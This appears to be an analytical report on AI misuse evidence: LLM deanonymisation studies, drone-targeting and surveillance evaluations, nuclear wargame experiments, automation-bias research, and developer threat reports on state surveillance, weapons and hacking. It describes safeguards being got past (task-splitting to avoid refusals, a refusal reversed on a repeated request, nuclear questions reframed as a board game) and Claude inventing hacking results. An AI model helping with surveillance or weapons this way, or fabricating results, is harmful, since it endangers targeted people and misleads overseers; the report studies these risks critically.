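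The system has four stages. A language model first condenses each person's posts into a short profile of jobs, places, interests and habits. Software then compares the profiles and shortlists the most similar candidates. A stronger model reads the shortlist and chooses the most likely match, or none. Finally, the system rates its confidence in each match so that users can discard the doubtful ones.

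When Lermen and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the matches were correct, the system found 45% of the people. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. The older method needs data that fits into a table, such as film ratings or lists of employers, whereas a language model can use whatever people write.

Success depends heavily on how much people have revealed in their posts. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the posts of 9,781 users of the discussion site Reddit in two, by film forum, and had the system match the halves using only the users' opinions of films. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both halves, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In a third test, they split Reddit users' comments by date, with a year's gap between the halves, and let the system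 use everything the users had written. It matched about a third of them at 99% precision.

It also matters how many people the system has to choose from. In the LinkedIn test, at 90% precision, recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew:

| Candidate accounts | Share of people found |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 89,000 | 55% |
| 1 million (projected) | 45% |
| 100 million (projected) | 27% |

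The first three figures are measurements. Lermen and colleagues projected the others by extending the trend, in which the figure falls by about nine percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold. The projection to a million is a moderate extrapolation. The projection to 100 million assumes that the trend continues over a pool more than a thousand times larger than any they tested.

### People who have no match

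The people in the LinkedIn test were probably easier to find than most. Lermen and colleagues knew the right answers only because those users had once linked to their LinkedIn page from their Hacker News profile. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, but someone who publishes such a link is not trying to hide, and a dissident would presumably write more carefully. The researchers accept that their recall may be too high for this reason, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be much the same for real targets.

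That argument has a gap, because everyone in the LinkedIn test had a Hacker News account to find. Most people don't have one, and any name the system offers for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues examined this problem separately with Reddit users. They report that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their system would find at least 9% of the people who did, at 90% precision.

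This is a much stronger claim than the test can support. Suppose a police force searches for 10 million people, of whom 1,000 have an account to be found. If the system finds 9% of those 1,000, it gives 90 correct names. For 90% of its list to be correct, it could add only ten wrong names from everyone else, an error rate of about one in a million. But the test included only 5,000 people without a match. Even if the system made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000, which would add about 6,000 wrong names to the 90 correct ones.

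The researchers also gave the whole job to an agent with web access. It correctly named 67% of 338 Hacker News users at 90% precision, working from profiles that again had no direct identifiers. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, so a government could run a million profiles for a few million dollars, although the list would contain many false names if most of the people were harder to find than these users.

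In the most realistic test, the agent read interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. Of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent identified nine correctly and two wrongly, judging by the researchers' own checks of the matches. These scientists had not linked their own accounts for anyone to find, but they publish papers under their own names, which gives an agent far more to search for than most people do.

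Developers could train their models to refuse such work, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that this would stop it. Each stage looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking, so a model given one stage at a time has little basis for refusing.

### Simulated drone attacks

For weapons, Anthropic tested whether models could write software to guide a small drone. A model received a description of the task and wrote a program that flew a simulated drone. After each flight, the model saw roughly what a human engineer would see, such as the flight path and camera images, and could revise its code. It had a fixed number of attempts, and the conditions changed slightly each time so that it could not memorise one scenario.

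In the first test, the drone had to hit a vehicle that an operator had already picked out. The test had nine settings with 60 launches each. Opus 5 did best, hitting a parked car in conspicuous colours on 80% of launches and a car moving at road speed on 47%. When the car's colours blended into the background, Opus 5 hit it on 8% of launches, and no other model hit it at all. None of the models could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys.

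Over all 540 launches, Opus 5 hit the target 20% of the time, compared with 13% for Mythos Preview, 10% for Mythos 5, 1.6% for Kimi K3 and 0.7% for Sonnet 5. These rates depend on how many hard settings Anthropic chose to include. More than two-fifths of Opus 5's hits came from the easiest setting. The rates also include early launches, when the software was unfinished. Someone building a real weapon would use the last version, which might be considerably better than the average.

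Opus 5 seems to have won by working carefully. It changed about 9% of its code between launches, while Mythos Preview changed 25%. It was also the only model to build its own small simulation of the drone, so it could find mistakes without using up a launch.

The next test was to drop a payload on a target. Anthropic counted a flight as successful if the typical miss was under five metres, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade. Against a stationary target, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 succeeded on nearly every flight, and even Kimi K3 succeeded on 83%. With a target moving at about three metres per second, Mythos Preview and Opus 5 succeeded on roughly three-quarters of flights and Kimi K3 on about half. With gusting wind and a weaving target, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights, and no other model succeeded on more than 7%.

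Armies often defend against drones by jamming satellite navigation or sending false signals, so Anthropic also tested navigation under interference. With a clean signal, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route. When the signal disappeared, the stronger models detected the loss and used the drone's other sensors. Opus 5 typically finished 15 to 20 metres from its destination and came within five metres on about a third of flights. Kimi K3 kept relying on the satellite signal and finished more than 100 metres away. A slowly drifting false signal misled all the models, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

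For now, jamming and camouflage would still protect a target against software that a model wrote on its own, and wind would also help.

### Following a person through an office

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, studied a surveillance task with an actual drone as well as simulations. The goal was to find a particular person in an office from a photograph and then follow them. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts and turned them into a benchmark called Drone-Bench:

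1. Build a map of the office from video.
2. Work out where the drone is on the map.
3. Fly from room to room.
4. Recognise the person.
5. Follow them.

The baseline for each part was software written with coding agents by Andon Labs staff, who know AI well but are not full-time roboticists. Of the 15 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. In its best run out of ten, it reached the baseline on every part except building the map, where it scored about half the baseline. On average it reached the baseline on three parts. Anthropic and Andon Labs estimate that models take about six months to go from first managing a task once to doing it consistently.

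Fable 5's software reached the baseline on four parts out of five but did not get the real drone through the office. It recognised and followed a person better than the researchers' own software did. However, mistakes in its map caused further mistakes in locating and steering the drone, which flew into a wall that the software had mistaken for a doorway.

Anthropic and Andon Labs say map-building is the one missing piece, and they expect the whole task to be "suddenly" within reach once a model can do it. That seems likely for this office. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, may already be close. It was not among the 15 models tested, but *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a jump in its spatial reasoning. Finding people on crowded streets would be a different task. The drone flew slowly in one building with few people around, and Andon Labs did not test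 it outdoors.

The models wrote software for the drone instead of steering it themselves. In *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, Andon Labs explained that models were bad at giving individual commands, such as "go forward 3m", and too slow to keep up with a person. GPT-6 Astra has a similar problem with robots: Williams reports that it controls them unusually well but has to pause for seconds between movements, and is far too large to run on board. Small open models are fast enough to be considered, but *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that, although they navigated well, they failed to follow the required procedure or to stop at the right time.

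An AI developer's safeguards can block help while someone is writing the software, but the finished program runs on the drone without the model. Closing the user's account at that point would prevent improvements but leave the existing drone as capable as before. The drone can also be cheap. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* describes a consumer drone following someone around a house with AI-written software.

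### How far behind open-weight models are

Drone-Bench included no open-weight models, so the comparison rests on Anthropic's own tests. Kimi K3's distance from the best Claude model varied a great deal from one task to another:

| Test | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs placed within 1 km | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Median error in finding a home from posts | 20 km | 26 km | 31 km |
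| Payload near a stationary target | nearly 100% | 83% | 92% |
| Payload near a moving target | 77% | 53% | under 50% |
| Drone hits a parked, conspicuous car | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Drone hits a car at road speed | 47% | 1.6% | 0% |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was fairly close to Claude at finding people but far behind at guiding a drone into a vehicle. A security service that lost access to Claude could therefore switch to an open-weight model and carry on much as before, while an armed group trying to build a guided drone would lose a lot of capability. Anthropic's safeguards should slow weapons work more than surveillance, at least until open-weight models catch up. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag covers only hacking, and there is no comparable figure for these tasks.

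The best Claude model also varied by task. Opus 5 led the drone-strike test, but its median error on photographs was almost five times that of Mythos Preview. A model's overall reputation is therefore a poor guide to how much it would help with a particular kind of surveillance or weapon.

### Whether the results are a floor

Anthropic argues that the drone results are "a floor rather than a ceiling", as AISI did about its hacking tests. The models worked alone, with no internet access, no ready-made solutions to adapt and no person to study the flight data. A motivated engineer would provide all three, and Anthropic thinks such a partner could correct many of the mistakes that held back the weaker models. The argument is convincing for the programming, because Opus 5's advantage came partly from good working habits, which a human could impose on a weaker model.

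But the simulation also left out some of the difficulties of using a real weapon. Its graphics were much simpler than a real scene, so the software did not have to handle everything a camera picks up outdoors. It also left out part failures and the differences in motors and sensors between drones. In other ways the simulation was too hard, because vehicles are easier to camouflage there and real drones may carry better cameras. An 80% hit rate in the simulator could therefore be higher or lower against a real car, and only real flights could show which. Anthropic itself says that nothing replaces testing on hardware.

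Some AI-written flight software works outside a simulator. In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) had a model write all the code for a drone's control system, including mapping and mission planning, and then flew a real drone with it. Drone-Bench's software also flew a drone, until it reached the wall. Neither drone had to hit a moving vehicle in wind. Anthropic also answers that it does not need the simulation to prove that the threat is real, because it has already caught people using Claude for such work. On this view, the tests are mainly useful for tracking how quickly models improve. They can do that even if the simulator is unrealistic, as long as higher scores in it correspond to better software outside it. Models have also improved steadily on *DroneBench*, a separate benchmark with four drone-control tasks, and recent ones succeed more than half the time.

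None of these tests measures uplift. Lermen and colleagues say that their agent does in minutes what could take an investigator hours, but their experiments compare it with older software, not with investigators. The drone tests did not include novices working from existing programs, although published methods are available for every part of the Drone-Bench task. Drone-Bench comes closest to a comparison with people, but its human team also used AI, so it can show when a model can do the task without the team but not how far the team would have got without a model.

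## Experiments on crisis decisions and human reliance on AI advice

AI can also cause harm by giving bad advice to someone who trusts it. Researchers have studied the advice and the trust separately. Some assign language models the role of national leaders in a crisis and record what the models choose. Others give people AI advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow it.

### Language models as nuclear leaders

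The best-known experiment on crisis decisions is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against each other or copies of themselves. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

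On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and produced a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, and each saw the other's signal and action only afterwards. A model could therefore build a reputation for doing what it had announced and later exploit that reputation.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The others ran from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number that the models could not see, such as 450 for a first tactical strike (a nuclear attack on a military target) and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the higher number generally gained territory,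 and a big enough lead won the game.

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at the deadline won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
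| Actions that matched the public signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Times the model reached 450 or above | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

The last row counts both sides when a model played itself.

Claude's actions usually matched its signals at lower levels of escalation, but at the nuclear levels it mostly went further than it had announced. It often threatened to destroy cities but never chose to. Gemini was unpredictable throughout and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war, which it did on the fourth turn of one game.

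GPT-5.2 also reached all-out war twice, but only because of a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a small chance that the game would raise it by one to three rungs. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that both games ended immediately, so the simulation never showed how a model would respond after starting a nuclear war by mistake.

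GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it reached 450 in one of its six appearances and lost to every other model. With one, it reached 450 every time. Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained in one situation may be dangerous in another. This is reasonable, but the deadline may not have caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, the model was told that an enemy attack was imminent and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the end of the regime. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the imminent-attack scenario that had no enforced deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline mattered.

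No model made a single concession in any of the games, even when it was losing.

### What the 95% figure counts

*AI Arms and Influence* reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games (20 of 21). Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts nuclear use at about 75%.

The difference probably arises because one figure counts games and the other counts sides. A game counts towards the 95% if either side reached 450, but only 32 of the 42 sides (76%) reached that level. Similarly, at least one side threatened to destroy cities in 76% of games, but only 43% of sides made such a threat. Live Science reports "approximately half".

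*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the same figure, 95%, for games in which the two sides signalled a willingness to use nuclear weapons and for games with tactical nuclear use.

Even the 95% figure may overstate how often a model fired a weapon. Payne counts every action at 450 or above as tactical use, but the options at 850 and 950 are only threats. A model that threatened cities without firing anything would therefore count as having used a tactical weapon.

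A single such action is also enough for a game to count, and the average game contained about 31 choices. Payne counted 28 choices at 450 or above after which the opponent had a turn to respond. Even if every side's last choice had also been at that level, the total would be 70 out of 658 choices, or about 11%. So nearly every game went nuclear by this definition, although the great majority of choices were below that level.

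In the paper, opponents backed down only 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions of any kind, including mere signals, though the figure is widely quoted as applying to nuclear strikes. For actions at 450 or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another, a difference of one case out of 28.

### Whether the games cause the escalation

Earlier experiments had also found that models escalated. In one, published in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models each run simulations of eight nations over 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, but the models also escalated from a neutral start.

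The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by changes to the scenario. Payne's study has no human players, so it cannot show that people would have used nuclear weapons less often in the same games. The newsletter skyresearch makes this criticism in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* and adds that 21 games are too few to support precise percentages.

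Critics also argue that the models escalate because they are playing a game. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says the study reveals more about how language models behave in games than about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Payne's rules support this objection, because the side that escalates further generally gains ground and a model that makes a concession falls behind. A real president would also have to consider the dead, the allies and the war's aftermath. Games may have this effect on people too. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, cites a 2021 study which found that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

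Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, provides better evidence on framing because he changed one thing at a time. He asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory, and retaliation was impossible. The prompt said the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians.

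Several models refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When he presented the same choice as a move in an academic board game, all nine answered. These are the launch rates for five of them in English, with 30 runs in each case:

| Model | Losing badly | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
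| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Touchent then changed the language while keeping the facts of the crisis identical. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. Telling the model to write out all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93%. When it was told to analyse the same English prompt in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

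Newer models are also sensitive to framing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, play out a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them to think about coercion. Escalation here included economic pressure and hostile rhetoric, so the result isn't evidence about nuclear weapons use.

Payne replies that framing cannot explain everything. All three of his models received the same descriptions of the two countries, but they behaved very differently, and each kept its own style whichever side it played. This is good evidence that models differ from each other, but Payne did not test how far any of them would escalate in a game that rewarded compromise.

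The critics are therefore right that nobody should read 95% as a forecast. But Touchent's results are still worrying, because two officers could give a model the same facts, word their requests slightly differently, and receive opposite recommendations without knowing that the wording was the cause.

### Advising a leader

No state is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as Payne (2026) acknowledges in *Shall we play a game?* He argues that the results still matter because models are starting to advise human strategists, and he expects armies to use them soon in lower-level combat decisions.

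A planner might ask a model to draft a president's options in a crisis. The president might never see the prompt, which could easily include a deadline or describe the threat as existential, since real crises often involve both. If the model drafts three options, the president may not ask why it left out a fourth.

Armies could also use a model to play the enemy in their wargames. If the model escalates more readily than the real enemy would, planners may prepare for an attack that isn't coming, and their preparations may alarm the other side. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a more careful use, in which a researcher gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames, and then runs specific scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. He uses the results to explore possibilities, not to predict what would happen.

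Payne's games also tested how well the models could predict a rival's next move. He counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 50 points of the opponent's actual choice. Claude's predictions were accurate 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. Some misses came at critical moments. In one, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, predicted an all-out conventional attack, and instead faced a nuclear one. The opponents were other AI models, so the scores may be a poor guide to how well a model would predict a human leader.

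### Following a wrong recommendation

Whether bad advice does harm depends on the person who receives it. In a 2022 experiment on automation bias, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

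People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging when to trust it. This suggests that a short introduction to AI might make a reviewer worse at judging its advice.

In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment* compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. The unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower mainly because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

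The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how reliable the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI in general than the civilians but less convinced that it was more accurate than people.

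Military training may explain some of this, but the cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds. The civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The adjustment for practice scores should remove much of this difference, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

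The study also looked for algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake of ignoring a machine that is right. It reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure may overstate aversion, because the number of rounds suggests that it includes people who had already given the right answer. The researchers say they cannot tell distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own first answers.

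### What a human reviewer can catch

The West Point result supports the hope that a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve the machine's decisions, will prevent errors. If a targeting system proposed 100 targets, ten of them wrong, and officers accepted 8% of the wrong ones, they would approve an average of 0.8 wrong targets.

But the conditions of the experiment made errors unusually easy to catch. Participants looked at the aircraft and made their own judgment before they heard from the AI. The researchers also excluded the harder rounds from this part of the analysis because one feature of the aircraft was hidden in those rounds, so nobody could check the advice by eye. An officer approving a target may see the AI's conclusion first and have no separate evidence about who is in the building. Even a careful, well-trained officer could then have no way to spot a mistake.

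The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time. Real systems should be right much more often, which may make their users less careful. *What is Human in Judgment* cites a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. If a better system made one mistake in 100 targets, but less careful officers accepted 80% of its mistakes, as many mistakes would get through as before.

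Each participant also saw only ten aircraft, too few to reproduce the pressure of a long target list, and the cadets had only a tiny amount of course credit at stake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an alternative in which the system runs without a person approving every decision, and someone steps in when something looks wrong. But that person has to stay alert, and research going back to the 1990s shows that alertness fades. The experiment did not test whether people miss problems because no alarm sounded, or use anything like the review times reported from real targeting, some of which are disputed.

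People can also make things worse by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Evidence from outside the military is mixed too. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Adding a person to a good system may therefore lower its average accuracy, although people working with AI could still have done better than people alone. An army might accept lower average accuracy if the person reliably stopped the worst mistakes, but average accuracy does not show whether they do.

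How much human intervention helps also depends on its timing. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, where human staff took over from an AI agent. They helped most when the agent had hit a technical problem, and much less when the system called them in only after a customer had become upset.

People disagree about human review partly because it has two purposes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces one to aviation, where a person is there to prevent accidents, and the other to debates about autonomous weapons, where a person is there to authorise the use of force. An officer who signs off on every strike serves the second purpose even if they never catch an error, because someone has taken responsibility.

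Human review is likely to be weakest in the kind of crisis that Payne simulated. A president who receives an AI forecast of a rival's intentions cannot check it as easily as a cadet can compare a wing with a picture in a guide, and may find out whether the forecast was right only after acting on it.

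## Misuse cases reported by AI companies

AI developers can partly tell whether people are using AI to spy on critics, build weapons or break into networks, which tests and experiments cannot show. They can do this because some of the people involved are their customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on customers they have caught. Most of the cases below come from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which covers operations it acted against between December 2025 and August 2026.

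### What a developer can see

When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can usually read what a customer asks, the files the customer uploads and everything the model produces, including any commands it runs as an agent. The developer may therefore discover a weapons programme by seeing the guidance software before the weapon exists, whereas governments and UN investigators have usually had to work backwards from recovered hardware.

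A developer's record of misuse covers only activity on its own service. It leaves out whatever the customer does by hand or with another company's model, and developers rarely learn what happens to the finished product. For example, a developer can see a police officer compile a list of dissidents without learning whether the police arrested them. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because when an AI agent itself breaks into a network and copies the data, the record includes the break-in. Developers' evidence of harm is therefore generally stronger for cyberattacks than for surveillance or weapons.

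Some services have agreements under which the AI developer keeps none of their conversations, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The absence of US agencies from Anthropic's surveillance cases is therefore not evidence of how those agencies use AI.

### Surveillance by Mali, China and Iran

A consultant in Bamako used Claude to build a platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, it covers about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise people by voice when they switch SIM cards. It also flags people who use encryption, infers who has been meeting in secret, and checks people against the national biometric register.

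An official can enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by a language model. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of the records involved. An earlier design of the tool required a warrant, but the final design does not, and it keeps the data indefinitely.

One person with an AI agent did the work of an engineering team, which confirms the second step of the scenario in which a poor state builds what once took a large agency. The case does not confirm the fourth step, in which the government uses the dossiers against its opponents. Anthropic cites detentions and abductions by Malian security services that Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented, but it does not connect any of them to Lakana 360 or say how many dossiers the platform has produced.

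The Chinese cases involve several offices. In one, an operator who was probably running a religious-affairs intelligence desk had Claude write files on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners. The templates had a field for each person's *zhuashou*, or "handle", something officials could use to pressure them. The operator also collected floor plans of religious buildings. According to Anthropic's summary, the unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. It is hard to tell how much labour Claude saved, because the case study gives no earlier staff numbers and an "investigation" could be anything from a summary of a few posts to a full dossier.

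Other users worked in or around the Chinese police and state security:

- A city's cyber police unit used Claude to monitor public opinion online and query a government surveillance database.
- A police academy student had Claude name ten private citizens for "control", which can mean coercive questioning, close monitoring or stopping someone from delivering a petition. Claude refused at first but gave way when the student asked again.
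- A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad, asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and wrote its own manual on using AI.

These cases confirm the first three steps of the scenario in which an authoritarian state finds and pressures its critics. The offices collected material, scored it and chose targets. Anthropic does not report that police visited any of the ten citizens, and a student's list may never have left the academy.

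Another Chinese operation did reach the people it was looking for. An operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to contact people in Syria and offer them money for information about Uyghur armed units. Claude translated the replies as they arrived, so Anthropic could see that the conversations were real. The operator also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom Chinese officials could threaten.

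In Iran, two units associated with paramilitary and domestic security agencies used 16 Claude accounts. Both supplied data to a central system called Arman. One unit claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It had Claude build a new interface for Arman and analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to write surveillance tools, including a browser extension that was presented as a prayer-times tool but collected the identities of social media users. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often helped with the software.

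Each file in Arman holds a person's national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, plus a tab labelled "action". The tab suggests that officials meant to act on the files, though Anthropic does not report what the entries said. The case otherwise confirms the same three steps as the Chinese cases. It is weaker evidence of added risk, because Arman already existed when Claude built the new interface. Profiling 6,388 people a year is also fewer than 18 a day, which an organisation with seven departments could probably manage by hand.

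Jacob Klein told Axios that AI makes surveillance cheaper without changing whom states target. That fits these cases well, since most of the victims belong to groups that the same governments have pursued for decades. But the Chinese religious files covered private citizens as well as cardinals, and nobody outside the office knows whether it would have compiled files on those citizens before it had Claude.

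### Three weapons projects

A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place of software engineers. The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours it was asking Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests the test had failed.

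The group had a model write the software, tested the result and asked for corrections, which matches the first two steps of the scenario in which a small group gains a weapons engineer. Anthropic has no evidence that the group built a working weapon. The group also knew more than the one in the scenario, since Anthropic says the people in its weapons-building cases already had the hardware and experience with it. A model that does the programming for people who can already build a rocket makes less difference than one that enables amateurs to build one.

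The Russian case involved a small team, probably freelancers, who began work in May 2026 on a swarm of explosive drones. They designed software to let the drones share information, choose targets (including people) and detonate without human approval. They trained an image-recognition model on footage of fighting in Ukraine to help the software distinguish enemies from friends. They loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards but tested the swarm only in simulation. They claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this.

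The scenario in which autonomous weapons choose the wrong target depends on someone building such weapons, and the Russian project shows that people are trying to do so with a commercial model. The project provides no data on how often these drones would mistake a bus for a troop carrier, but the risk of mistakes would probably be high because combat footage from the internet is a poor substitute for trials near civilians.

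A researcher in China with links to the army's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to write roughly 16 software modules for suppressing an enemy's air defences. The software ranks radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, then works out which to jam first and how to divide the jamming flights among them. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and several air bases.

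Software that proposes targets is the second step in the scenario where target lists grow faster than people can check them. But that scenario is dangerous because individuals are selected on uncertain evidence, and an air base is much harder to misidentify than a person whose phone records look suspicious. Anthropic does not report that any military unit adopted the software.

### Two hacking campaigns

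The Russian espionage campaign comes closest to confirming a whole threat scenario. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state espionage group. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were especially interested in military drones. AI agents helped build their tools, checked whether security products detected them, and rebuilt any that were detected. The hackers copied email from at least eight organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

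This record includes every step of the scenario about states and skilled criminals, from choosing the targets to taking the data. But Midnight Blizzard was breaking into governments long before it could use Claude, and Anthropic does not say how many of these intrusions would have failed or taken longer without Claude. The best evidence that AI made the attackers more capable is the automatic rebuilding of detected tools, because it removes a delay that defenders used to impose.

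A single French-speaking activist ran the other campaign for a month, using AI access keys stolen from other customers. The activist tracked 42 targets, including political parties, media organisations and think tanks in Europe, and broke into at least 14. They took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform. The activist then combined stolen data from several sources into a dark-web search service where anyone could search by name for people connected to a particular political movement.

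This activist succeeded with a third of a short list of targets, whereas attackers in the scenario about people with little skill try thousands of organisations and fail with nearly all of them. Claude also helped to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and it worked on at least four sites. That part of the case is closer to the scenario in which attackers use flaws before defenders can fix them. Anthropic presents the case as AI turning a minor activist into an advanced attacker, but it does not say what the activist could do beforehand, so the activist may already have been a good programmer who gained speed more than skill.

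### The dispute over the 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group it believed was working for the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations in September 2025 and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, handling tactical tasks such as finding flaws and sorting stolen data. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. But Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check what it reported.

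Many security researchers were unimpressed. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but objected that nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done.

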